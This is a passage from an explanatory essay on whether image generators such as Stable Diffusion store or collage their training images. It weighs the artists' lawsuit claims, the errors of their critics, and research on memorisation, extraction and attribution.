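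They also explained how the storage was supposed to work. During training, the program adds noise to a picture a little at a time and records how each addition changes it. It then finds and stores the sequence of steps that would turn the noise back into that picture. Once the program has done this for every training image, the model is much like a folder of billions of JPEG files, only more tightly compressed. Given a prompt such as "a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream", the program selects compressed pictures whose captions mention those things and blends them.

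The lawyers are right that training adds noise to pictures and that the network learns to remove it. But every picture adjusts the same weights, so the network does not keep a separate sequence of steps for each one. The program also starts from a grid of random numbers, so a prompt does not select stored pictures. To support their claim about blending, the lawyers reproduced a diagram from a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho and colleagues, in which two photographs of faces become one convincing face. The researchers had supplied both photographs, whereas someone who types a prompt into Stable Diffusion supplies none.

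The lawyers also wrote that a human artist could easily draw a dog wearing a baseball hat while eating ice cream, but that a system like Stable Diffusion could not, because the training data were unlikely to include a picture with all three elements. Yet they had just printed some of the system's attempts, and by their own description all the dogs seemed to be wearing baseball hats and one seemed to be eating ice cream. Generators have since become much better at such combinations, which weakens the argument further.

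The lawyers conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training image, but they still called every output a derivative work, arguing that it came exclusively from copies of copyrighted images. The compressed copies mattered so much to them because, if they exist, an artist does not have to find an output that looks like her work. Everyone whose pictures were in the training data also has roughly the same claim, which helps in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of many.

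### Corrections, some of them also wrong

Andres Guadamuz, who writes about technology law, published a reply two days later on his blog, TechnoLlama. He briefly explained diffusion and wrote, "this is not a collage." He said that a trained model contains no copies of its training data, because a model that did would be an "unwieldy behemoth of unfathomable size". He called the theory about derivative works "homeopathy copyright", because under it the slightest trace of a picture in the training data would make an output infringing. Anyone with an image in the collection, including Guadamuz, could then sue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) cautioned more mildly that the collage description might not capture how the generators work.

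The journalist Timothy B. Lee also asked experts about the claim for his Understanding AI article *Copyright lawsuits pose a serious threat to generative AI*. He wrote that the artists would win easily if it were true. But Eric Wallace, a computer scientist at the University of California, told him that the complaint had "technical inaccuracies" and was "stretching the truth a lot". Wallace pointed out that a file of a few gigabytes is far too small to hold compressed copies of all, or even very many, of the training images. He accepted that copying sometimes happens, having co-written a study that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion.

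EFF called the description of training as compression "just wrong" and calculated that the model has less than one byte of information per training image. It claimed only that the model could not be storing copies of all the images, and left open whether it stored any.

These corrections contain errors too. Guadamuz's statement that a model has no copies was too strong, as Wallace and his co-authors showed later that month. EFF divided four gigabytes by the more than five billion images in the whole LAION-5B collection, but Stable Diffusion trained on subsets of it. Lee's account of training describes the encoder and decoder that shrink and restore a picture, but omits the noise estimation that makes the generator a diffusion model. If artists had to describe diffusion correctly before they could complain, the same standard would disqualify some of their critics.

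But some of these errors matter more than others. EFF's conclusion still holds with the correct figure, which is still less than two bytes per image, and Lee's readers could follow his legal argument without knowing about noise. Guadamuz's error is more serious, because if a company told a court that its model contained no copies, a single extracted picture could prove it wrong.

The same test helps with the defence that advocates always simplify. A judge does not want a lecture on neural networks, and "compression" is not an absurd word for what training does. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint*, filed in November 2023, quoted researchers led by Yaodong Yu at Berkeley, who had concluded that large models were unlikely to do anything beyond compressing data and interpolating, and François Chollet of Google, who had compared deep learning to a database.

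A simplification is harmless if the conclusion still follows when someone puts the details back. "The generator learned from her pictures" leaves out nearly everything about noise and weights, but adding those details would not make the sentence false. Adding them can make "The generator contains a compressed copy of every picture" false, because a program can compress a dataset by summarising its patterns without keeping enough to rebuild each item. The lawyers needed such copies to exist, because they had argued that every output was derivative on the grounds that it came from those copies.

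The lawyers seem to have been more willing to give up the word "collage" than the idea behind it. The amended complaint no longer uses the word in its headings or introduction, but it still claims that the model finds and stores a sequence of denoising steps for each training image.

### What a false accusation can cost

On 16 January 2023, three days after the artists sued, a group of technology enthusiasts launched a website that annotated the mistakes in the complaint. They wrote on Product Hunt that "frivolous lawsuits based on ignorance deserve a response" (*Stable Diffusion Frivolous*, 2023). According to the Center for Art Law, the site compared people who fight new technology to "whittlers mad at power tools". The complaint was mistaken about compressed copies, but the comparison was a judgement about the artists' character, and it did not address the objections of an artist who understood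 the tool and opposed how a company had made it.

A reader of Guadamuz's post similarly wrote that a suit based on the collage idea would fail because "it is just a big misunderstanding", but added that the ethical questions about AI were far from resolved. Some people who dismiss a lawsuit also treat those questions as settled, so an artist who cares about them has a practical reason to avoid the collage claim.

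Lawyers for Andersen, McKernan and Ortiz wrote the complaint, not the artists themselves, and at least one of the lawyers had a technical background. Matthew Butterick introduced himself on the website where he announced the suit as "a writer, designer, programmer, and lawyer". "Artists misunderstand the technology" is therefore a poor description of what happened. But the lawyers filed the complaint in the artists' names, so the artists bear the consequences, and to some extent so do the many others they proposed to represent.

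At a nominal $1 per image, Butterick also valued the misappropriation at roughly $5 billion, ten times the estimated value of the largest art heist in history. This sum does not depend on the collage claim, because the number of images is the same whether or not the model stored them. But it falls by more than half if the developers used only the 2.32 billion images with English captions. A person who wants payment therefore has a reason to describe the training data accurately, even if she does not care what happens inside the model.

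Guadamuz called the suit "a risky gamble for artists", because a defeat could settle a question that had been open since the Google Books case, in which American courts allowed Google to scan library books for a search engine. Artists who had never said anything about collages would then have to live with the result, including any whose pictures a model really had memorised. This has not happened so far. A judge dismissed most of the claims in October 2023 but let the artists revise them, and the new infringement claims survived further motions to dismiss, according to Techdirt's *The AI Copyright Hype* (2024). Evidently, describing the technology badly at first does not always end a case in an American court.

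The collage claim can also point towards the wrong remedy. Suppose the illustrator persuades everyone that the problem is that the model stores copies of her foxes. A developer could respond by removing duplicate images from the training data, which EFF says can substantially reduce the risk that a model will reproduce them. The developer could then train a new model, test it and announce that it had fixed the problem. Her foxes would still be in the training data without her permission, so she would have been better off objecting to that from the start.

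EFF worried more that the artists might win. It called their theory "extremely dangerous for artists" because any work that incorporated any aspect of another person's art would be a derivative work, even if the two did not look alike. An illustrator who had copied the way her favourite artist draws eyes could then be in legal trouble. Copyright law currently allows such borrowing if the result is not "substantially similar" to the original or if the borrowing is fair use. When a reader asked Guadamuz about a plan to hire a lobbyist for artists, he similarly asked whether artists really wanted stronger copyright, which could affect fan art.

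The artists' lawyers could answer that their theory was about software. They claimed that a generator's outputs come exclusively from stored copies, which is not true of a person who has looked at faces as well as pictures. I think this distinction would protect the illustrator who borrows a way of drawing eyes. It is less reassuring for a concept artist who paints with a folder of two hundred reference images open on her computer. Those images are stored copies, and her painting may owe a lot to them. If resemblance no longer matters, she has to argue about how much of the painting came from somewhere else.

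EFF and Lee also warned that copyright victories could help large companies. Lee expected that Google, Microsoft and Meta could afford licences, but that a firm like Stability AI, which had trained its model for around $600,000, might not be able to. This is a reason to doubt that copyright is the right tool for artists, but it doesn't show that they need to describe diffusion accurately, since a perfectly accurate lawsuit against training without permission could also help large companies.

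### Repeating a company's boasts

Critics of a technology sometimes get their errors from the people who sell it. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype" in an essay that Belshaw quotes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. The critics Vinsel described believe and repeat a company's exaggerated account of what its product can do, but say the result will be terrible instead of wonderful. Vice later applied the idea to warnings that AI will kill everyone, and admitted that its own journalists often liked such stories.

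The collage claim fits the pattern well. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, said in September 2022 that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate any of those". The following February he said it had made "the most efficient compression in the world". The artists' lawyers quoted a milder remark in their first complaint, then included these two and others like them in the amended complaint.

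Mostaque's boast is wrong for the same reason as the artists' accusation. He put the number of images at two billion, so a two-gigabyte file has room for about one byte per image. If he had been right, the artists would have been right too, and Stability AI would have had a much worse legal problem.

The lawyers also exaggerated without his help. They defined a work "in the style of" an artist as one that other people would accept as that artist's own, and said only a few very talented people could do this for even one other artist. They then wrote that image generators do it "with ease", which is odd because they claimed in the same document that the machine cannot draw a dog eating ice cream. Hollie Mengert had thought that imitations of her own pictures captured only the surface. An artist who tells clients that a machine can perfectly replace her may be wrong, and she is helping the company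 advertise its product.

Still, it is reasonable to quote Mostaque against his own company. As chief executive, he had better access to the facts than any illustrator, and lawyers routinely use a defendant's statements as evidence. But his remarks are good evidence of how Stability AI promoted its model and poor evidence of what the weights contain. A careful critic could have used them only to show that the company had told the public one thing and might now have to tell a court another.

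The remarks also support the complaint that people demand accuracy mainly from artists. Guadamuz, EFF and Lee all told their readers that the artists' lawyers were wrong about compression, but in the pieces discussed here, none of them mentioned that Stability AI had been describing its model in nearly the same way. This omission does not make the collage claim any truer, but it could have left readers thinking the confusion began with the artists, when the company had put it in a launch announcement.

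Vinsel's more recent criticism applies less well to this dispute. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objected in 2024 that scholars who talk about harm prefer to study much-hyped technologies that hardly anyone uses yet. But image generators were already in wide use in 2023, and artists' complaints were mostly about their own pictures and jobs, so they did not depend on speculation about the future.

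### Memorisation papers in legal arguments

Lawyers who cite scientific papers to avoid the mistakes of the first complaint can still get things wrong. Nicholas Carlini led some of the first studies that extracted training data from generative models, including the one with Wallace. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) complained that lawyers on both sides were misusing this work. He had studied memorisation as a privacy risk. If a hospital releases a model trained on patients' records, an attacker might extract them. He therefore looked for data such as faces and telephone numbers, used prompts designed to make the model fail, and reported a lower bound on how much it had memorised.

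In the amended complaint, for example, the artists' lawyers quoted the paper by Carlini and eight co-authors as saying that "diffusion models are explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set." Carlini agreed that he had written something like this, but he was contrasting diffusion models with an older kind of generator, which learns by trying to fool a second network. A diffusion model instead receives noisy versions of training images and learns to recover the originals. He did not mean that the finished model is supposed to reproduce those images.

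Carlini explained this with a distinction borrowed from some of his co-authors. In machine learning, an "objective" is the function that training uses, such as the squared error in the noise estimate, while a "goal" is what people want the model to do. In January 2023, the artists' lawyers wrote that a diffusion model's "primary goal" was to reconstruct copies of its training data. In November they changed this to "primary objective". The new wording is technically more accurate, but most readers would take it to mean the same thing.

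Another example favours the developers. Someone arguing that models rarely copy wrote that researchers generated 175 million images and found only 109 duplicates or near-duplicates of training images. Carlini called the 175 million figure "just wrong" in this context. The researchers had tested 350,000 training images and generated 500 outputs for each, making 175 million in total. Dividing 109 by that total counts every attempt separately but counts a reproduced picture only once, even if it appeared in most of its 500 attempts.

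With 350,000 as the denominator, the researchers extracted about one image in 3,200, compared with about one in 1.6 million if the denominator is 175 million. EFF wrote that the chance of a training image turning up in the output was "literally less than one in a million", even with a prompt designed to produce it. EFF did not show its calculation, but its figure is consistent with using 175 million, the denominator Carlini rejected. EFF had accused the artists' lawyers of getting the technology wrong, and it seems to have made a mistake of its own that helped the artists' opponents.

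Even the smaller denominator does not give the true rate of copying. The researchers chose images that appeared many times in the training data, which models are more likely to memorise, but they counted only extremely close matches, so they missed looser copies that might matter to a court. Carlini said that a study designed around copyright might have found a much higher rate, but that he did not know because nobody on his team had done that experiment. He advised lawyers to conclude only that models sometimes output their training data. He thought the judges who had discussed his papers had mostly understood this better than the lawyers.

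A similar problem arose in 2026 over a study of language models and books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models trained further on some books could then reproduce up to 85–90% of others. A. Feder Cooper, who studies memorisation and its legal significance, argued in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that this headline result was invalid. Cooper published the note in September because current and prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the study in copyright cases.

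In the book study, researchers gave a model a detailed summary of a passage and asked it 100 times to write the passage out. They then counted every run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book, and added the runs together. Cooper objected that five words in a row can easily match by chance, and that researchers normally require about 37. The summaries could also supply the names, events and phrases that a model needed to produce a match. The researchers could have tested how much this mattered by repeating the experiment on books published after the models' training, which the models could not have memorised, but they did not. Cooper accepted that the study had also found some long passages that the models had memorised, the longest around 460 words.

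People can make similar mistakes with pictures. If an output and one of the illustrator's pictures both show a fox in snow, that is weak evidence that the weights encode her picture, a bit like a five-word match, because the model could have learned about foxes and snow from thousands of other images. She would need a much closer resemblance, in details that other artists' foxes do not share.

An output can also resemble an artist's work because the prompt included that work. Some generators accept images as prompts, and the amended complaint has a whole section of outputs made by using the plaintiffs' own pictures this way. If the illustrator uploads her painting of a fox and gets back a similar fox, the similarity may come from the upload. She could check by uploading a fox that she painted last week and never published. If the generator imitates that one just as closely, the similarity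 is not evidence of memorisation. The outputs might still support a different objection, that the product makes it easy for people to produce substitutes for her work.

Cooper also treats that as a separate matter, because research on memorisation and extraction does not automatically show whether an output could replace the original in the market. In the book study, for example, the matches were scattered fragments that a reader would need the real book to put in order. Conversely, an illustrator may lose a commission to a generated picture that copies nothing in particular.

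In this case, researchers made the alleged mistakes. The plaintiffs who contacted Cooper asked an expert about a study before relying on it, which is what people who want better-informed criticism should hope for. Such help may become harder to get. Cooper complained that many recent papers on AI and copyright rest on misconceptions, and that a growing share of the work comes from people with a personal stake in the lawsuits. For every misconception Cooper cleared up, five more seemed to appear. Cooper still answers questions by email but has decided not to start new work in the area for now.

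## Experiments on how much image models copy

In the argument over the artists' lawsuit, one side claimed that an image generator is a collage tool, and the other that it stores nothing from its training data. Researchers can test both claims on Stable Diffusion because anyone can download its weights and look up the pictures it was trained on. The simplest test requires only the size of the weights file.

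### What a few gigabytes can hold

Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights, according to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), the study that Carlini later said lawyers were misusing. At four bytes each, the weights take up about 3.6 billion bytes. Divided equally among two billion training images, that would be 1.8 bytes, or about 14 bits, per image. A unique serial number for each image would take 31 bits, so the file is too small to hold even the serial numbers.

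Stable Diffusion's file is too small to hold copies of all its training pictures, even compressed ones. A program can save space by recording shared features once, but it still has to record whatever makes each picture different. Stable Diffusion's own encoder shrinks a picture to 16,384 numbers. At one byte per number, the file could hold about 217,000 shrunken pictures, or one in 9,000 of those used in training, with no room left for anything else.

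Researchers give different numbers of training images. Nasr and colleagues put it at 160 million, while others describe training on more than two billion images and then further training on 600 million. The lower figure allows 22 bytes per picture, which is too little to store a typical picture.

But a model need not divide its space equally among pictures. A thousand pictures at 50,000 bytes each would take up 50 million bytes, about 1.4% of the file. The file is therefore too small to hold a copy of every picture but has room for copies of a thousand. Finding out whether the weights hold any copies requires examining what the model produces.

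### Looking for copies in ordinary output

A few months after Stable Diffusion's release, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues tested how much image models copy in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022). They counted a generated picture as a copy if it contained an object, in the foreground or background, that appeared identically in a training image, ignoring minor changes such as those flipping or cropping might cause. They did not count imitation of style.

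Researchers picked 9,000 images at random from 12 million that Stable Diffusion had trained on, used their captions as prompts and generated one picture from each. A copy-detection program then compared every result with all 12 million images and scored the closest match. About 170 results, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying in that group.

Many of the copies were partial. When a prompt included the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the results contained the same sofa from the training data, beneath whatever art the prompt described. In other pictures only the background came from a training image. Somepalli and colleagues wrote that the model could make images by "piecing together foreground and background objects that it has memorized", which is fairly close to the collage claim. However, they found strong matches of any kind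 in fewer than one output in fifty.

None of the 9,000 generated images matched the picture whose caption had served as the prompt. This is evidence against the claim by the artists' lawyers that a prompt selects stored pictures by their captions. A caption could still make the model reproduce a different training image if it contained the right phrase.

The study established that Stable Diffusion copies, but the 1.88% figure is only a rough estimate of how often, and could be too low or too high. The researchers searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, because they did not have room to store the rest. They knew they were missing copies, since the model also produced Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not among those 12 million images. The figure could be too high because they used captions from the training data as prompts, and these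 may trigger copying more often than the prompts people normally type.

The same researchers also trained smaller models on photographs of celebrities' faces. Models trained on 300 or 3,000 photographs blatantly copied them, while a model trained on the full collection produced faces that were similar to the training images but not the same. The researchers also generated 100,000 pictures with a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and noticed no significant copying. Models trained on more data generally copied less, but Stable Diffusion still copied despite being trained on far more data than any of these models.

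Duplicates partly explain the copying. A typical image in the 12 million had about 11.6 near-identical copies in that set, but the images that Stable Diffusion reproduced most closely had an average of 34.1. Somepalli and colleagues did not think duplication was enough on its own. Their small models had copied pictures from sets with few if any duplicates, and repeating every picture a thousand times should not change the model if the number of training steps stays the same. Copying seems to happen when training returns to the same picture many times, either because the picture has many duplicates or because the set has few other pictures.

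### Extracting particular pictures

Nasr and colleagues looked for memorised images in Stable Diffusion. They tried 500 times to reproduce each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data, using the image's caption as the prompt.

Their method relied on the fact that different noise normally leads to different pictures. If at least ten of the 500 results were nearly identical, the model was probably reproducing something it had memorised. Simple comparisons produced false alarms, for example because many pictures had grey backgrounds, so the researchers cut each picture into 16 tiles and required even the least similar pair of tiles to match. They then compared the suspicious results with the training images, using this distance:

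ℓ(*a*, *b*) = √( Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² / *d* )

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the values of the same colour in the same pixel of two pictures, and *d* is the number of values in each picture. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and the maximum is 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG puts it at a distance of about 0.02 from the original. Nasr and colleagues counted pictures within a distance of 0.15 as copies, and 94 qualified. They also inspected the top 1,000 candidates by eye and reported a total of 109 copies, although they described the extra pictures as "a further 13", which would make the total 107.

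This standard is strict. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable one, but it did not count as a copy because every training image was at least 0.3 away. The model had learned from many pictures what Obama looks like, without reproducing any one of them. That distinction might not reassure someone who worries about her face appearing in generated pictures.

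Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. At most about a dozen were other art or graphics. About 35% of the extracted images carried an explicit notice restricting their use, and most of the rest had no notice. An illustrator can fairly cite the study as proof that the weights encode some copyrighted pictures, but it contains little evidence about illustrations.

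Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, partly because the researchers had chosen heavily duplicated images to test. They therefore tried again with unusual images, meaning those least like their neighbours in the training data. They extracted none of the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion. They also tried 500 on Imagen, a larger Google model that the public could not download, and extracted three, each of which appeared only once in the training data. At least some models can evidently memorise a picture that is neither famous nor widely reposted.

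Nasr and colleagues also extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in Imagen's training data and concluded that Imagen memorised at a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion. That comparison is uneven, because the top 1,000 are a more extreme selection than the top 350,000 used for Stable Diffusion. The test on unusual images is better evidence for the same conclusion.

Removing duplicate training images reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. The researchers trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny photographs, and found 1,280 training images among about a million outputs. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, the number fell to 986. They expected a bigger improvement for models like Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely linked to duplication. But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*,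 found that newer systems still produced "template verbatims", even when their developers had removed duplicates. These copies, like the sofa beneath the changing wall art, keep most of a training picture but vary parts of it, so a program has to mask the varying parts to recognise the match. Webster extracted training images from several systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4.

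### Why some pictures stick

More recent research has looked for causes besides duplication, such as the way Stable Diffusion handles text. The model turns every prompt into a list of the same length and fills the unused places with padding. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports that the padding contains near-copies of the numbers that mark the end of the prompt. Those numbers summarise the prompt's meaning, so repeating them amplifies its influence and makes copying more likely. Stable Diffusion 2.1 does not have these repetitions, and the paper attributes a substantial drop in exact copies to their absence.

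If this is right, the chance that a model reproduces a picture depends partly on the padding, an engineering detail unrelated to the picture. The artist could not have known about it, and apparently most researchers didn't either until recently.

*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) attributes copying to a combination of large models, a strong connection between words and pictures, and too much reliance on particular captions. It also treats copying as a matter of degree, which fits the earlier results better than a yes-or-no test, since a repeated sofa, a recognisable Obama and a nearly exact photograph all draw on training images, but in very different amounts. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that copies of part of a picture are harder to detect and prevent than copies of the whole,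 so researchers may undercount partial copies.

The same review covers LoRA, which takes little computing power and trains an existing model further by adding a small set of new weights. The more weights a person adds, the more the result tends to memorise. This matters to artists like Hollie Mengert, whose imitator used a different method but also trained a model on a few dozen of her pictures. Somepalli and colleagues saw the most blatant copying with small training sets. Such sets do not always lead to copies, since Mengert thought the results captured only the surface of her work. Still, an artist who suspects copying probably has a better chance of finding it in a hobbyist's model of her work than in a general one.

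Some remedies work while the model is making a picture. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes a method of steering the process away from a memorised image without retraining. A developer could use such a method to prevent copies without changing the weights. This may satisfy people who care about outputs, but it wouldn't address the objection of someone who doesn't want her picture encoded in the weights, and it would make it harder for her to prove that the picture was there.

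### Film frames from Midjourney

Reid Southen, a film artist whose credits include *The Matrix Resurrections* and *The Hunger Games*, used Midjourney as an ordinary subscriber, without seeing its weights or training data. In late 2023 he found that short prompts about films could produce images nearly identical to shots from those films. He then ran further experiments with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. They described the results in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, published in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2024.

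They began with prompts that named a film, such as *Avengers: Infinity War*. They then left out the names of films and characters, and still got Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian. Finally, they tried to get whole film frames without naming a film, and the single word "screencap" was enough. In Science News Explores' *Does AI steal art or help create it?*, Southen said that the same word produced Spider-Man and Elsa from *Frozen*. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 also produced well-known characters from the prompt "animated toys".

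Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks but did not report how many attempts this took. Their pictures, like the cases of language models reproducing text that they called "existence proofs", show that copying happens but not how often. Famous films are also easy for a model to reproduce, because the web is full of stills from them.

Generated characters are weaker evidence of memorisation than near-copies of film frames. A generated Darth Vader may be like the generated Obama, a new picture of a figure that appears in the training images from many angles. This may matter a great deal to the company that owns the character, but it does not show that the weights encode any particular picture. A near-copy of one film frame, with the same pose, lighting and background, is much harder to explain without memorisation. Southen could recognise such a copy without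 knowing anything about noise or weights, because he knew the films. Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and again when he opened new accounts.

### How a model makes something new

Extraction proves that models sometimes copy, but it doesn't show what they do the rest of the time. Nasr and colleagues wrote that a failure to extract anything might have counted against the idea that models "copy and interpolate" their training images, but that their success left the question open. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) offer an answer for some simple models.

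They start from a puzzle. A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in a spoiled picture, and one can work out mathematically what the best possible estimate would be. Let *x* be the noisy picture, let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the training pictures, and let *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ be the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture, as before. The best guess at the clean picture is a weighted average of all the training pictures:

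*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where *w*ᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖*x* − *a*ₜ*x*ᵢ‖² / 2*b*ₜ²)

The shares *w*ᵢ add up to 1, and a training picture gets a larger share the closer it is to the noisy picture. Suppose there are only two training pictures, one entirely black and one entirely white, and the starting noise gives black a share of 0.6. The best guess is then a dark grey. Removing some noise moves the picture towards that grey, which is closer to black than to white, so at the next step black's share might be 0.7. Black's share keeps growing until it reaches 1 and the picture is black. With two billion training pictures, the process also ends at one of them.

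A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore only repeat its training data. Real models make original images only because they don't perfectly learn what they were trained to do. Kamb and Ganguli wanted to know why these images still look sensible.

They studied convolutional networks, which work out the noise at each pixel by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. Two properties of these networks prevent the perfect estimate:

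- *Locality.* The estimate at a pixel depends only on a window around it. Distant parts of a picture therefore develop independently, and one corner can move towards one training image while another corner moves towards a different one.
- *Equivariance.* Since the filters are the same everywhere, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. A patch from the top left of a training image can therefore turn up at the bottom right of a new one.

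Equivariance without locality would produce only shifted copies of training images. A model with both produces what Kamb and Ganguli call a patch mosaic, in which each pixel takes the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches the pixels around it. If the training set is again one black and one white picture, and the window is three pixels wide, the model can make any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the same colour as most of the nine pixels in its window. There are a huge number of these patterns, and none need resemble either training picture as a whole.

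To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli used the training images to calculate what it predicted for a given starting noise, then ran trained networks from the same noise. The only thing they had to measure in the trained networks was the size of the window, which shrinks as the noise is removed. They scored the match with *r*², which is 1 when the prediction is perfect. Their summary gives a median between 0.94 and 0.96 on four sets of small pictures (handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and celebrities' faces), but their detailed results are slightly lower for clothing (0.93) and everyday objects (0.90). The theory also reproduced mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. These occur because the window is less than about five pixels wide by the final stages, so one part of a pair of trousers develops without regard to how many legs there already are.

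This gives the collage claim limited support, because new pictures from these models do behave like combinations of small pieces of training images. But the pieces can be only a few pixels across, and a collage made of them may not contain anything that an artist would recognise as her own. The theory also does not show that the weights store the patches. Kamb and Ganguli's calculation looks up the training images each time, whereas a trained network produces similar pictures using only its weights, and could do so without keeping a library of patches.

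Kamb and Ganguli's theory covers much simpler models than those artists complain about. Stable Diffusion works on compressed versions of images (latents), responds to text and uses attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. Attention breaks the theory's assumption of locality, which is that each part of a picture depends only on nearby parts. When Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on a network with attention, using the everyday objects, the median match between its predictions and the network's output on 100 pictures fell to 0.77. That was still well above the 0.48 they got by assuming the network repeated training images. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object. The theory does not explain what attention adds, and nobody has yet shown that Stable Diffusion produces pictures in the way the theory describes.

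### Tracing a picture to its sources

If a new picture draws on many training images, an artist might ask how much of it is due to her. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked what the model would have produced without her work. Training another model for every artist would answer this directly but take far too much computation, so they built a model from removable parts.

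Their model is a group of smaller diffusion models whose noise estimates they average. Each artist's work trains some of the smaller models, and no two artists have the same combination. With four models, for example, Anna's pictures might train the first and second, and Ben's the first and third. Switching off the first and second removes all influence of Anna's pictures, but Ben's still influence the output through the third. Four models have six possible pairs, so they can handle six artists this way. In an earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), most groups had 22 models, and choosing 11 at a time would give 705,432 combinations.

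Dai and Gifford generated a picture, then generated it again from the same noise with each part of the training data removed in turn, and measured the largest change. They did this with 24 groups of models, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. For most groups they removed one image at a time, for six all pictures of one person, and for two all the work of one artist. The more images a group had trained on, the less any single removal changed the result, which they call attribution decay.

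A group of models trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. The picture changed a great deal without Campin's work. Another group, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced a picture whose closest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, but this picture hardly changed without any of Jones's work. Someone comparing the generated landscape with Jones's painting might have wrongly concluded that the model took it from him.

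Dai and Gifford checked that their unusual model was not responsible for the effect by training 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits. Two used full sets of 256 and 1,024 images, and each of the others used one of these sets with one image left out. Removing an image again made less difference with the larger set. To rule out the simpler explanation that each artist is a smaller share of a larger collection, they also divided the digits into 96 groups and always removed one group, whatever the size of the collection. The effect remained. However, they made these groups at random, so the groups were much more alike than different artists are.

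Gordon (2026), in *When AI art has no author*, quotes Dai as saying that if removing each piece of data in turn leaves the output the same, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. This is true of each piece taken separately, but it does not show that the pieces have no effect together. If a motion passes by 100 votes to 20, removing any one voter would not change the result, yet the voters still passed it together. Dai and Gifford did not test removing many artists at once, and they say that their findings do not rule out tracing a picture to larger groups, so artists as a group can still say that the picture depends on them.

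An artist's influence may also survive the removal of their work from the training data. Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that a model trained without David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* might still make something like it if the training data contained traces of it, such as parodies or glimpses of the painting in other pictures. The test would then show that Hockney's own pictures made no difference, even though the parodies would not exist without him. Dai also saw an irony for anyone who regards training as infringement: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

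Attribution decay describes typical outputs, and memorised pictures are exceptions. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that models trained on about a billion images can still produce near-identical copies, and they put the rate at around one in a million. That rate appears to count every generated picture as a separate attempt, a calculation Carlini rejected. They also did not test prompts that name an artist. Their text-prompted models generated pictures of faces, so the results are weak evidence of what a "Greg Rutkowski" prompt would produce in a model that wasn't trained on his pictures of dragons.

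### Forty fox pictures

The children's book illustrator who found forty of her pictures in LAION's list could try some of this herself. Stable Diffusion is free to download, and the list includes her captions. She could generate 500 pictures from each caption, 20,000 in all, and look for results that keep repeating. Nasr and colleagues extracted about one in 3,200 of the images they tried. At that rate, she would have roughly a one in 80 chance of finding at least one copy. Her real chance is probably lower, because they tried the most duplicated images in the collection. It would rise if she also counted looser copies. Her best starting point would be a picture that appears on many websites, such as the cover of a popular book.

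If the model produces one of her foxes, with the same pose and the same misshapen tree behind it, she has shown that the weights encode that picture, but not whether they encode the other 39. If none of her foxes comes out, she has learned much less, because she may have used the wrong prompt or the developer may be suppressing copies. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods needed outside help such as captions or access to the training data. She has neither for Midjourney, so she can only type prompts and compare the results with her own work. Southen also relied on typing prompts, but he was looking for some of the most reproduced images in the world.

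An artist cannot measure how much her work contributed to a generated picture. Dai and Gifford's test works only on a model built from removable parts, so she cannot apply it to a generator that already exists.

An artist may care more about style imitation, which counting copies doesn't measure. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether a program could consistently recognise the work of each of 372 prolific artists. It could for 89.3%. They judged that generators put about 20% of the 372 at risk of having their styles copied. Those artists could have a strong complaint about imitation even if nobody ever extracted one of their pictures, and pictures by the others might still be among the copies.

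## Studies of what artists and lay people think the models do

To find out whether artists misunderstand image generators, researchers have to ask people how they think a generator works. Several teams have done so, mostly with a few dozen people at a time, and found that mistaken ideas are common. It is much less clear whether these mistakes are why people object.

### Searching and mixing

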